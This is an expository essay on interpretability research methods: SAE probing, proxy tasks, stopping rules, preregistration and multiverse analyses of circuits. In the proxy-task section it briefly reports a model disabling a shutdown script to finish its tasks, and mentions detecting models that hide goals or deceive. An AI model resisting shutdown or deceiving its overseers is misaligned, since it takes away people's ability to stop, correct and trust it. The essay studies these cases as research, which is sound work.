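Marks thought the probing experiment tested the wrong claim. He argued that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The failure would then be evidence against the idea that classifiers should use few concepts, and would leave open whether SAEs find the right ones. Nanda replied that anyone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness should expect them to work on tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the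 right concepts.

Smith and colleagues partly concede the point, saying they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. If they had promised to abandon SAEs after losing this comparison, they would have done so because of a test they later doubted. They avoided that mistake by weighing many results together, but outsiders can't tell how much evidence would have reversed their decision. The conditions they mention for returning to SAEs, an important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the method's main faults, are just as imprecise.

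Evidence since then has mostly supported their caution. Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading SAE types on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

### Time limits and proxy tasks

In December 2025 the DeepMind team gave more general advice, based partly on its regrets about SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It now thought these scores had revealed little about whether SAEs were useful, and that practical tests would have shown this sooner.

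The team recommended choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that stands in for a more distant goal. For example, researchers who eventually want to catch models that hide their intentions could try to discover a secret goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Researchers should try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and use complicated ones only if those fail.

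In one case, the simple methods were enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like resistance to shutdown, but the model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

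For open-ended research, the team advised setting a time limit in advance. It aims to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising, and to drop it if there are no signs of progress. At the end of the period, researchers should try to show that their findings help with a proxy task. If they can't, they may extend the period once, with another fixed limit.

This is closer to a stopping rule than anything the team reported for SAEs, but it sets a date for the decision without specifying the required result. The team also allows researchers to choose the proxy task after making their discovery. Success on such a task is exploratory and needs a new test.

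### The case for continuing

Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. Leo Gao has advocated long-term, ambitious work on understanding networks. One argument for such work is that two accounts of a model can predict the same behaviour on every available task and differ only about what happens inside it. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest may both pass the same proxy task.

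Critics also object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have dropped them if they had considered only plans likely to produce useful results within ten years. On this view, a field that rewards success on proxy tasks will become good at those tasks and stop trying to explain how models work.

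The DeepMind team accepts part of this criticism. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a proxy task by flagging statements such as "I should lie now", and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. It also agrees that some researchers should do basic research. But it says a proxy task can test understanding directly if it requires researchers to predict the result of a new experiment. It suspects that too many researchers already prefer intellectually satisfying projects, and that researchers are more likely to persist too long than to stop too soon.

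A time limit makes researchers abandon more good methods when those methods are slow to show promise. Suppose 10 per cent of methods will eventually work, and 5 per cent of the rest look promising after two weeks.

| Good methods that look promising within two weeks | Chance that a method will work if it does not look promising | Good methods abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 70% |

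In the first case, two weeks without progress is a strong reason to stop. In the second, it hardly lowers the original 10 per cent chance, and a team that always stopped then would abandon most of its good methods. Two weeks may be plenty for testing a new prompt but far too short for developing a new kind of SAE. Stopping too late is also harmful, because every month spent on a failing method is a month not spent on a better one. Stopping early does less harm if other teams continue, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* considers it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs if someone has a promising direction.

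The researcher can write a stopping rule for her use of SAEs. She lists five behaviours in advance and gives herself three months. For each behaviour, she separately deletes the best SAE feature and the direction found by a linear probe, then compares the effects on new sentences. If the SAE feature's effect comes within five points of the probe direction's effect on fewer than two behaviours, she stops using SAEs to find the parts of a model that cause its behaviour. She may still use them to suggest hypotheses, and will reconsider if a new type of SAE passes the same test.

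Before relying on this rule, she should check that a good SAE could pass. She can run the comparison on a toy network whose true features she knows, using those features in place of an SAE's. If even the true features do worse than the probe, she can't use this test to decide whether to abandon SAEs, and she needs a different one.

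## How preregistration records failed predictions

The researcher now has falsification conditions, validity gates and stopping rules for feature F. Preregistering them helps readers check that she wrote them before seeing the results, and find out which predictions failed as well as which succeeded. If readers can't do both, the conditions, gates and rules are of little use to them.

### The procedure

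For F, the researcher would take seven steps.

1. **Pilot.** She tries out her method on sentences that she will not use in the test, to find faults and choose the sample size.
2. **Freeze.** She writes down her hypotheses, thresholds, gates and stopping rules, along with the code that will turn results into verdicts. She runs the code on made-up results, including some that should fail.
3. **Timestamp.** She deposits everything with an outside registry that records the date and does not let her edit the file.
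4. **Run.** She carries out the experiment as planned.
5. **Score.** She gives every registered prediction a verdict, including those that failed or that a gate made unscoreable.
6. **Log deviations.** For each change to the plan, she records the date, the reason and which results she had already seen. An entry might read, "Removed 12 duplicate sentences before opening any results."
7. **Label later analyses.** She marks anything she thought of after seeing the data as post hoc.

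McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make a similar demand of developers of commercial models in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They ask whether developers stated falsification conditions and registered them in advance.

### A registered study of a forgotten rule

Li and Sreedhar published a complete record of this kind for their study of small language models that learned to match pronouns to names, continuing "Sue cried because" with "she", and then forgot the rule. The models had 11.5 million parameters and were trained on either TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, or filtered web text. As a control, they used sentences like "Tom cried because", where the correct pronoun, "he", is also the more frequent one. A model that failed the control had lost more than the rule, so they gave no verdict on its run.

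They began with 18 models, using three amounts of data and three random seeds for each of the two text collections. The rule survived in all nine models trained on stories and in none of the nine trained on web text. They then replaced every "she" that supported the rule in the training stories with "he", which destroyed the rule in all three runs. A similar edit to "an", applied in five increasing doses, lowered average accuracy in choosing between "a" and "an" from 96 per cent to zero.

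### Forty-two predictions

Li and Sreedhar registered 42 predictions in ten groups. For seven groups they also named a falsifier, a result that would refute the group's main claim.

| What the predictions concerned | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot on amounts of data | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Survival across texts and amounts of data | 4 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
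| Public models from other developers | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Critical-frequency theory | 0 | 2 | 0 | Not triggered |
| What changes inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 | Triggered |
| Restoring the pronoun rule | 3 | 3 | 2 | Triggered |
| Destroying the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Timing of the restoration | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not triggered |
| Destroying the "a" and "an" rule | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
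| New kinds of test sentence | 3 | 0 | 0 | Not triggered |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 |

One of the triggered falsifiers concerned Li and Sreedhar's prediction that enough supporting sentences would restore the pronoun rule. No run recovered at any of four doses, the largest of which was three times the density at which the rule survives in the stories. They now present this asymmetry between destroying and restoring a rule as a main finding and include it in the title. Without the record of the failed prediction, a reader could assume that they had expected the result. They tried restoration on only one rule, so whether the asymmetry holds for others is untested.

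The other falsification condition that was met concerned the margin, the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he" after a girl's name. They had predicted its sign for every model, assuming that all the web models would end below 50 per cent accuracy. One ended at 77 per cent. Because the prediction covered every model, this one run was enough to falsify it.

Small and harmless misses also counted as failures. One prediction about a public model missed its threshold by 0.008. Another prediction, that the control sentences for "a" and "an" would stop working at the highest dose, failed because accuracy on them stayed at 94 per cent or above in all 18 runs. That result made the experiment easier to interpret.

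Readers can also check a paper's summary against the record. Li and Sreedhar write in their discussion that the critical-frequency theory predicted which rules survive, but both of the theory's registered predictions failed.

### Gates, amendments and unread seeds

Six of the eight unscoreable verdicts came from gates on measurement. For example, a run's margin counted only if it had reached at least 0.5 at some point in training, and a group of runs needed two valid seeds. The other two came from a gate on the edits, which withheld a verdict if an edit damaged at least two of four unrelated abilities. Both of those predictions would have passed without the gate, so it reduced the number of successful predictions.

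A dated amendment registered the later test of the timing explanation, with four predictions and a conclusion for every possible outcome. The prediction about early sentences failed, while the prediction that late sentences would not restore the rule was correct. The other two could not be scored because only one of the three early runs gave a usable margin. The falsifier for this group depended on the same measurement, so it could not have been triggered, and the fact that it wasn't is no evidence for the claim.

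A few scoring rules came later than they should have. Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise" when they edited "an", but they didn't define "within noise" until scoring, when they chose a margin of 0.05 before computing the verdicts. The averages all lay between 0.98 and 1.00, so any reasonable margin would have given the same verdict.

To catch scoring mistakes, they wrote a second program directly from the registered text, without using the first program's code. The two programs had to agree on 19 verdicts for made-up data before anyone read the real results of the destruction and restoration experiments. They call the second program an "independent verifier" but name no outside person who wrote or ran it. It protects against coding errors more than against a misunderstanding built into both programs.

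They saved 18 models with three new seeds to test the revised theory. They registered two predictions about these models and will score them once with the frozen code. They had not yet examined the models when they submitted the paper, and they do not appear to have published the result by early October 2026. Until they do, the 42 verdicts include no replication of the original grid on new seeds.

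### Labels for the cases in between

Li and Sreedhar separate registered predictions from post hoc analyses and give verdicts only to the predictions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) studies whether language models compute intermediate values that they never write down, such as a + b in a problem whose answer is a + b − c. An appendix gives every analysis a status under a finer scheme than Li and Sreedhar's, with four main labels.

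| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | A dated commit froze the thresholds and verdicts before the run | The first study of a + b scored 0.118 against a threshold of 0.15, so the verdict was "unclear" |
| Rule before running | The author knew other results, but wrote down how to read this one before seeing it | Ranking a + b among 31 combinations of the inputs, which weakened the claim |
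| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data existed, but the author had not registered it | A digit copied from the question left a trace at the end of the prompt |
| Pilot | The author used the run to design a later test, without a decision rule | Finding where a model uses a country when asked for its capital |

Researchers can preregister a study with very different amounts of prior knowledge. After the first study narrowly missed its threshold of 0.15, Shalev Merin set a threshold of 0.025 for the second. The word problems in that study passed, but a comparable score of 0.052 would have missed the old threshold by a wide margin. The second study followed its registered rule, so a reader has to know about the first study to see how much easier the test had become.

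Another change is easier to defend. A test for computed values failed to detect a value that the model was certainly about to write, so Shalev Merin replaced it. The new test had to pass on two fresh cases with known answers, and it raised no false alarms in 420 newly simulated cases without a computed value. The author applied it to the original questions only after these checks, but already knew the old test's results on those questions and says so in the status table.

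The table also records a mistake in the frozen code, which required 90 per cent accuracy before a result could count, while the registered plan required 50 per cent. Shalev Merin corrected the code after the first run and left the statistics unchanged. A dry run with made-up data at 60 per cent accuracy would have exposed the mistake.

### Ways to get around a registration

Li and Sreedhar released their registration in their own code repository so that readers could check that each prediction came before its data. But a repository's owner can choose the dates on its entries and rewrite its history, so an outside registry gives stronger proof of when a document existed. An easier option is to give someone else a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

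Even proof of the document's date doesn't show when the experiment was first run. Psychologists who recruit hundreds of volunteers would find it expensive to run a study in secret before registering it. But one of Li and Sreedhar's models took about 30 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, and all their training took about 36 hours of processor time. Someone could run the whole study privately in two days, then register only the predictions that worked. Their twelve failed predictions suggest that they didn't do this, but a study with no failures would lack that evidence.

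For F, a colleague could write the 1,000 test sentences and release them only after the researcher registers the test. In a study that trains new models, the researcher could commit to taking her random seeds from a future public lottery draw. She could still try other sentences or seeds first, but she could not see the results of the registered test before registering it.

A long list of predictions can also hide important failures. For the study of model merging, Zhu fixed 81 predictions in advance, and two of the three headline predictions turned out to be false. Those two failures lower the overall pass rate by only 2.5 percentage points, so reporting only that rate would have obscured them. Zhu instead identifies the headline failures and reports the confidence assigned to the predictions beforehand, because a failure is more informative when the prediction was made with 95 per cent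 confidence than with 55 per cent.

Li and Sreedhar's total needs similar care. One of the successes in restoring the pronoun rule was a prediction that a trace of added support would not be enough, which was bound to pass once the largest doses had failed. Another was half of a single registered prediction that, at the dose matching the density in the stories, the margin would turn positive and the behaviour would recover. The margin turned positive but the behaviour did not recover, and the table counts this as one pass and one failure.

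Gates can excuse failures too, and a simple calculation bounds their effect on the pass rate. Li and Sreedhar's pass rate is 65 per cent if we leave out the unscoreable predictions, 52 per cent if we count them all as failures, and 71 per cent if we count them all as successes. For F, the researcher could report the same kind of range and the verdict each gated result would have received. If most of the gated results would have been failures, readers should ask whether she chose her gates to excuse them.

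### What happened in psychology

Psychologists adopted preregistration after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published findings. According to Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism*, the evidence that it works is mixed. Deviations from registered plans are common, especially in sampling and statistical analysis. Close to half of the plans on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, remain unpublished, partly for lack of clear positive results. One prominent study claimed that preregistration and other rigorous practices had produced highly replicable findings. Critics then pointed out that its main claim about those practices had not been preregistered, and the study was later retracted.

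The evidence is stronger for Registered Reports. For these, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and promises to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

This was not a controlled comparison, because nobody assigned studies to one format or the other at random. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, or to repeat a finding they doubt. If t is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, the expected share of positive results at the 5 per cent level is

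t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05.

If three quarters of the hypotheses in ordinary papers are true and the studies have 80 per cent power, about 61 per cent of the studies should report a positive result. The choice of hypotheses could therefore explain the difference between 44 and 61 per cent, but hardly the difference between 61 and 96 per cent. To reach 96 per cent honestly, more than 90 per cent of the hypotheses would have to be true and the studies would need more than 90 per cent power, which Choi considers implausible.

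The comparison also can't separate the effect of registering a plan from that of the journal's promise to publish. A researcher who registers her own study of F has no such promise. If her predictions fail, she still has to decide to write up the results and find somewhere to publish them.

### Why predictions might deserve extra credit

Choi argues that preregistration can be justified in principle while researchers wait for better evidence. The argument rests on predictivism, the view that data support a theory more strongly if the theory predicted them than if someone built the theory to fit them. On the most common version, data can provide this stronger support even if they were already known, as long as they were not used to build the theory. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, but it still strongly supported general relativity because he had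 not used it to construct the theory.

Philosophers disagree about why prediction matters, and Choi finds a reason for preregistration in each account. One reason comes from an example by Patrick Maher. Peter correctly predicts 99 coin flips, while Adel reports them after they have happened. If both say that the next flip will be heads, we should trust Peter, because his record suggests that he has a reliable method. But if Peter had made thousands of sets of predictions and shown us only the best one, we would have much less reason to trust him. A record is informative only if it includes the failures, and a full list of registered predictions gives readers such a record.

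Selective reporting can also create a pattern. Choi imagines a paper that reports 20 coin flips in which heads and tails alternate perfectly, although the researchers had registered a plan for 35. They could have made an ordinary random sequence look orderly by leaving out 15 flips. An interpretability researcher could do the same by reporting only the layers at which an ablation gave the expected result.

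These arguments show what a registration can offer when it is honest and complete, but not whether researchers usually produce one. Choi accepts that preregistration will eventually need empirical support.

### Rubin's objection

A common defence of preregistration is that it lets readers judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, replies that this depends on what "severe" means. For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A hidden search makes a test less severe in this sense. If a researcher runs three independent tests at the 5 per cent level and reports only the one that succeeds, her real risk of a false positive is 14 per cent. Rubin agrees that a precise registration can help readers discover this.

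Karl Popper measured severity differently. For evidence e, a hypothesis h and background knowledge b, his formula is

severity = P(e given h and b) / P(e given b).

Nothing in the formula depends on how the researcher found her hypothesis or how many others she tried. Popper also wanted a test to set the hypothesis against a serious rival, and other scientists can judge this from the published argument. Rubin concludes that preregistration adds nothing to either judgement. On this view, the 14 per cent matters only to someone who draws a joint conclusion from all three tests, and a claim about one hypothesis keeps its 5 per cent error rate. (Popper did write that criteria of refutation should be laid down beforehand, but Rubin reads this as an agreement that scientists may later revise.)

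Readers need to know where a hypothesis came from to decide how far to believe it. Suppose a test passes 90 per cent of true claims about features and 5 per cent of false ones. If the researcher had independent reasons to give a claim an even chance of being true, passing raises that chance to about 95 per cent. If the claim was one of 10,000 equally plausible candidates, only one of them true, passing raises its chance from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 560. An honest account of the search would give readers the same information as a registration, but the registration helps when they can't be sure the account is complete.

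Rubin also objects to registrations that allow deviations. Suppose a researcher notices something odd in her test sentences and changes her analysis to suit them. With another sample, she might have noticed something else and made a different change. Nobody can list all the changes she might have made, so nobody can calculate the whole procedure's false positive rate, even if the registered plan was described as flexible.

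The objection is weaker when the researcher writes down the permitted changes beforehand. A rule such as "If the unedited model answers fewer than 90 per cent of questions correctly, give no verdict" is then part of the procedure, and she can simulate its effect on the error rate. Rubin's point still applies to changes she did not foresee. She can report both the original and revised analyses, but she needs new data before treating the revised result as confirmed.

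### Exploring without a plan

Some researchers worry that too much emphasis on registered tests would hold back a young field, where careful observation may teach more than a precise test of a bad question. Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, defends qualitative exploration. He argues that close observation can reveal structure too rich to be an accident of the method, much as early users of the microscope saw cells before anyone had a theory of them to test. Some critics in psychology similarly think that preregistration distracts from the bigger problem of poorly developed theories.

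Preregistration allows this kind of work because it applies only to the later tests. If the researcher had fixed her plans too early, she might never have noticed F.

It is unclear whether rich structure can count as evidence by itself. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions in BERT, which is a reason for caution. Those patterns were real features of the sentences but gave little evidence about whether the model used the directions. But some structure may be so detailed that no random direction would produce anything like it.

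A researcher can test this without giving up qualitative judgement. Suppose she thinks F's strongest sentences show an unusually subtle grasp of negation. She registers a plan to put them alongside the strongest sentences for each of 50 random directions, then asks colleagues to rank the sets by how clearly they show negation, without telling them which set is which. If several colleagues independently rank F's set first, they have confirmed her impression of the sentences, but they haven't shown that the model uses F.

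## How sensitivity analyses reveal fragile findings

A sensitivity analysis repeats a test under other defensible choices to see whether the conclusion changes. Preregistration stops the researcher from choosing her analysis after seeing the results, but the analysis she registered is still only one of many she could have defended. She deletes F at every token and asks "Is the door locked?". A colleague who deleted F only at the last token, or worded the question differently, might reach the opposite verdict on the same model. Readers who see only her result cannot tell how the other analyses would have turned out.

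### From one analysis to a multiverse

Psychologists developed the main tools for sensitivity analysis. Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019), in *increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*, discuss a finding that women's religiosity depended on a combination of their fertility and their relationship status (p = 0.012). Computing that p-value required deciding which women to count as highly fertile and which as single. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, used research on this topic to show that analysing a single data set can mislead. They proposed a multiverse analysis, which runs the same analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices would produce. In interpretability, the choices also include the ablation method, the metric and the prompts. One complete set of choices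 is called a specification.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a way to display and test the results of different analysis choices. A specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. If all the negative estimates come from one metric, readers can quickly see that.

Because specifications share the same data, their results tend to agree, which makes a simple count of significant results hard to interpret. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, about 10 per cent of specifications linked birth order to positive reciprocity. The researchers compared the real specification curve with curves from 500 data sets in which they had shuffled birth order.

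People also disagree about what a multiverse is for. *IPMAN* (2026) contrasts an estimate-centric reading, focused on the range of results, with a specification-centric reading, focused on which choices change those results. It argues that current graphs make it hard to see which choices matter.

### Choosing the specifications for feature F

The researcher can build a small multiverse in five steps.

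1. List each choice she made, with the reasonable alternatives and an argument or published precedent for each.
2. Leave out any option that she could not defend as her main analysis, that duplicates another option, or that tests a different claim.
3. Combine the remaining options in every possible way.
4. Register the list, her main analysis and a rule for summarising the results.
5. Run every specification and report them all, including those that crash or fail a validity gate.

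| Choice | Options she keeps | An option she leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How to delete F | Set its activity to zero, or to its average on plain sentences | Subtract its contribution, which is the same as setting it to zero |
| Where to delete it | At every token, or at the last token of the sentence | At whichever token gives the largest effect, because that uses the results |
| Question | "Is the door locked?", "Is it true that the door is locked?" or "Would you say the door is locked?" | "Is the door unlocked?", which tests what F carries and not whether the model uses it |
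| Control | Either of two features found with shuffled labels | A random vector, which is too weak a comparison |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 specifications. She gives each a verdict under her usual rule. She calls the finding stable if at least 20 are "supported" and none is "falsified", fragile if at least five are "falsified", and undecided otherwise, though these cut-offs are arbitrary.

She can also test all 24 specifications together. For each sentence, she randomly decides whether to swap the labels "F deleted" and "control deleted", using the same decision in every specification. She repeats this 500 times and checks how often the median D across the specifications is at least as large as the real median.

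### How the test changes a circuit's score

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. For the indirect-object task, a common measure is the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 Small scored 87 per cent.

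*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much this faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done. The paper identified six choices in an ablation, such as whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace their activity with, and at which tokens. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for Wang's circuit, the scores ranged from below zero, where the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100 per cent, where it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The ablation that best matched Wang's hypothesis gave a median score well above 100 per cent.

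Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1 logits, and the circuit's are both 2.

| Method | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Average the leads, then divide | 2 / 2.5 | 80% |
| Divide for each prompt, then average | (50% + 200%) / 2 | 125% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the results across prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt first and got substantially higher scores for the same circuit. They also found prompts on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent, so a good average can hide large errors in both directions.

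*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) concludes that a circuit is a product of the whole estimation procedure as well as the model. It adds that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

### When many explanations fit perfectly

A better metric might not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error. On average, they found 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

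Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that implemented them. They found that both algorithms fit, in a total of 159 ways, even when they intervened on the intermediate steps.

The problem worsened with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. These networks are far simpler than language models, but the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

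Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanations are for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, but someone who claims to have found the algorithm it uses has to rule out the others.

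### Fifteen thousand analyses of one behaviour

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, dated August 2026, measures how often defensible analytical choices change the conclusion about a real language model. Its motivation is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such a document is of little use if a second analyst with the same model and software would have written something incompatible.

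Mahale studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small and took every option from published software. The grid combined seven ways of scoring connections during the search, 22 combinations of ablation method and corrupted prompts, four evaluation metrics, three size thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random seeds. Of the 18,480 planned specifications, 15,840 ran and 7,561 yielded a circuit.

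A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where it was concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involved (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale registered this program and the decision rules before the main run, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome.

The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications, chosen at random, lead to different statements. If N specifications produce a circuit and n_c of them lead to statement c, the flip rate is

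F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the statements. (This F has nothing to do with feature F.) Suppose three specifications say "early layers" and two say "late layers". There are ten possible pairs. Three pairs agree on "early" and one agrees on "late", so six disagree and the flip rate is 60 per cent. The formula gives the same answer: 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.6.

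| Pairs of specifications compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the same random seed | 73.1% |
| Pairs with the same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Pairs with the same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| All pairs, with circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Pairs with the same circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last figure is still above the registered limit of 20 per cent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1 per cent of the specifications. Under Mahale's rule, an explanation is fit to file only if the most common statement covers at least 80 per cent, and stricter versions of the rule require 90 or 95 per cent.

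### How far to trust the flip rate

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The selected circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections, so the smallest included only the highest-scoring connections and the largest included almost a third of the total. The strongest connections could be in late layers even if most of the relevant ones are in early layers. The second most common statement, "late layers, sparse" (28.5 per cent), could therefore be true along with the most common one, although Mahale says that they contradict each other.

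Circuit size also affects the finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4 per cent of its connections. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 10,000 can share at most 0.1 per cent of their combined total, and 18 per cent of pairs combine these two sizes.

Holding size fixed removes this problem, but the resulting flip rate of about 27 per cent averages two very different groups. Mahale's counts imply a rate of about 45 per cent among circuits of the same size with up to 2,000 connections, and zero among those with 5,000 or 10,000. The zero means little, because random sets of connections that large also always gave a single statement.

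The comparison with random circuits reverses for the same reason when size is held fixed. Over all sizes, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than random circuits of matching sizes (73.2 against 67.7 per cent), which seems to suggest that the search was worse than picking connections at random. Among circuits of the same size, the discovered ones were more stable (27.5 against 42.3 per cent), so Mahale doesn't treat the first comparison as a finding. The reversal comes mostly from the circuits of 10 connections, which supply over half of the same-size pairs. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the discovered circuits still disagreed more than the random ones.

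Missing results are another concern. One of the seven search methods crashed every time because of a software error, which Mahale did not fix because the study was testing the software as published. A further 8,279 specifications (52.3 per cent of those that ran) yielded no circuit that met the size-selection rule, and the losses were very uneven.

| Evaluation metric | Specifications that yielded no circuit |
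|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit harms the behaviour) | 0.3% |
| KL divergence (how far the output probabilities change) | 63.0% |
| Logit difference (the right name's lead) | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone) | 77.9% |

The comprehensiveness metric accounts for about half of the surviving specifications and more than three quarters of the pairs that share a metric, so the flip rate of 59.4 per cent mostly describes that metric.

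The missing results do not change the verdict that the explanation is unfit to file. Even if every specification that crashed or yielded no circuit had led to the most common statement, that statement would cover only 76 per cent of the planned grid, still below the 80 per cent threshold. Whether the verdict holds beyond one small model and one task is unknown. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, including what would count as a failure to replicate, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

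### Disagreement that does not show fragility

A finding is fragile if two specifications test the same claim and give incompatible answers, but specifications that seem to disagree may be answering different questions. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another input changes nothing, because position 5 is position 5 in every input, so the connection seems irrelevant. Setting its activity to zero destroys the position information, so the connection seems essential. Both results are correct, because the first method finds what the model needs to distinguish one input from another, while the second finds everything it needs to do the task. Three automatic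 search methods had appeared to miss part of this network's true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

Analyses with different specifications can also find different parts of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They used words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 37 per cent, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39 per cent. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore came from the search itself, rather than from the model copying rare and common words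 in different ways.

Makou and colleagues then tested what the differences between circuits did by adding the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core that all the circuits shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band the connections came from. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules. Some circuits transferred less well. In the largest model, circuits found with common words got 72 per cent of rare-word prompts right, while circuits found with rare words got 92 per cent of common-word prompts right. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

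Mahale argues that the circuits were not interchangeable because they succeeded on different prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60 per cent of the time on whether they got a prompt right, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the circuits had been interchangeable, a high flip rate would show only that the search kept finding different versions of one mechanism.

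This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits got about 51 per cent of prompts right. If the score only records which of the two names the circuit ranks higher, that is no better than chance, and circuits performing at chance will disagree whatever mechanism they came from. The most accurate circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. A transfer test like Makou's, limited to circuits that perform the task well, would be more convincing.

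The researcher can ask the same questions about F. If deleting F lowers "no" answers to "Is the door locked?" by 9 points more than the control, but not to "Would you say the door is locked?", her claim is fragile, because the effect should appear with both wordings if the claim is right. If two searches return different features that have the same effects on new sentences, she can still claim that the model uses this information, but not that F is the only feature that carries it.

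### Sensitivity checks that hide failures

Many papers include a few extra analyses to show that a result is robust. If authors choose which ones to include after seeing the results, those analyses are also a selective report. Suppose the researcher runs all 24 specifications and only nine support her claim. She could still present those nine in an appendix as robustness checks and omit the other 15.

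A researcher could also vary only choices that don't affect the result. Mahale could have reported perfect agreement across 2,067 specifications by looking only at the circuits with 10,000 connections.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. In the example with three specifications for "early" and two for "late", adding five trivial variations that all give "early" lowers the flip rate from 60 to 36 per cent. "Early" now covers 80 per cent of the specifications, just enough to meet Mahale's loosest rule. Conversely, someone who wants a finding to look fragile can add poor methods that are likely to fail.

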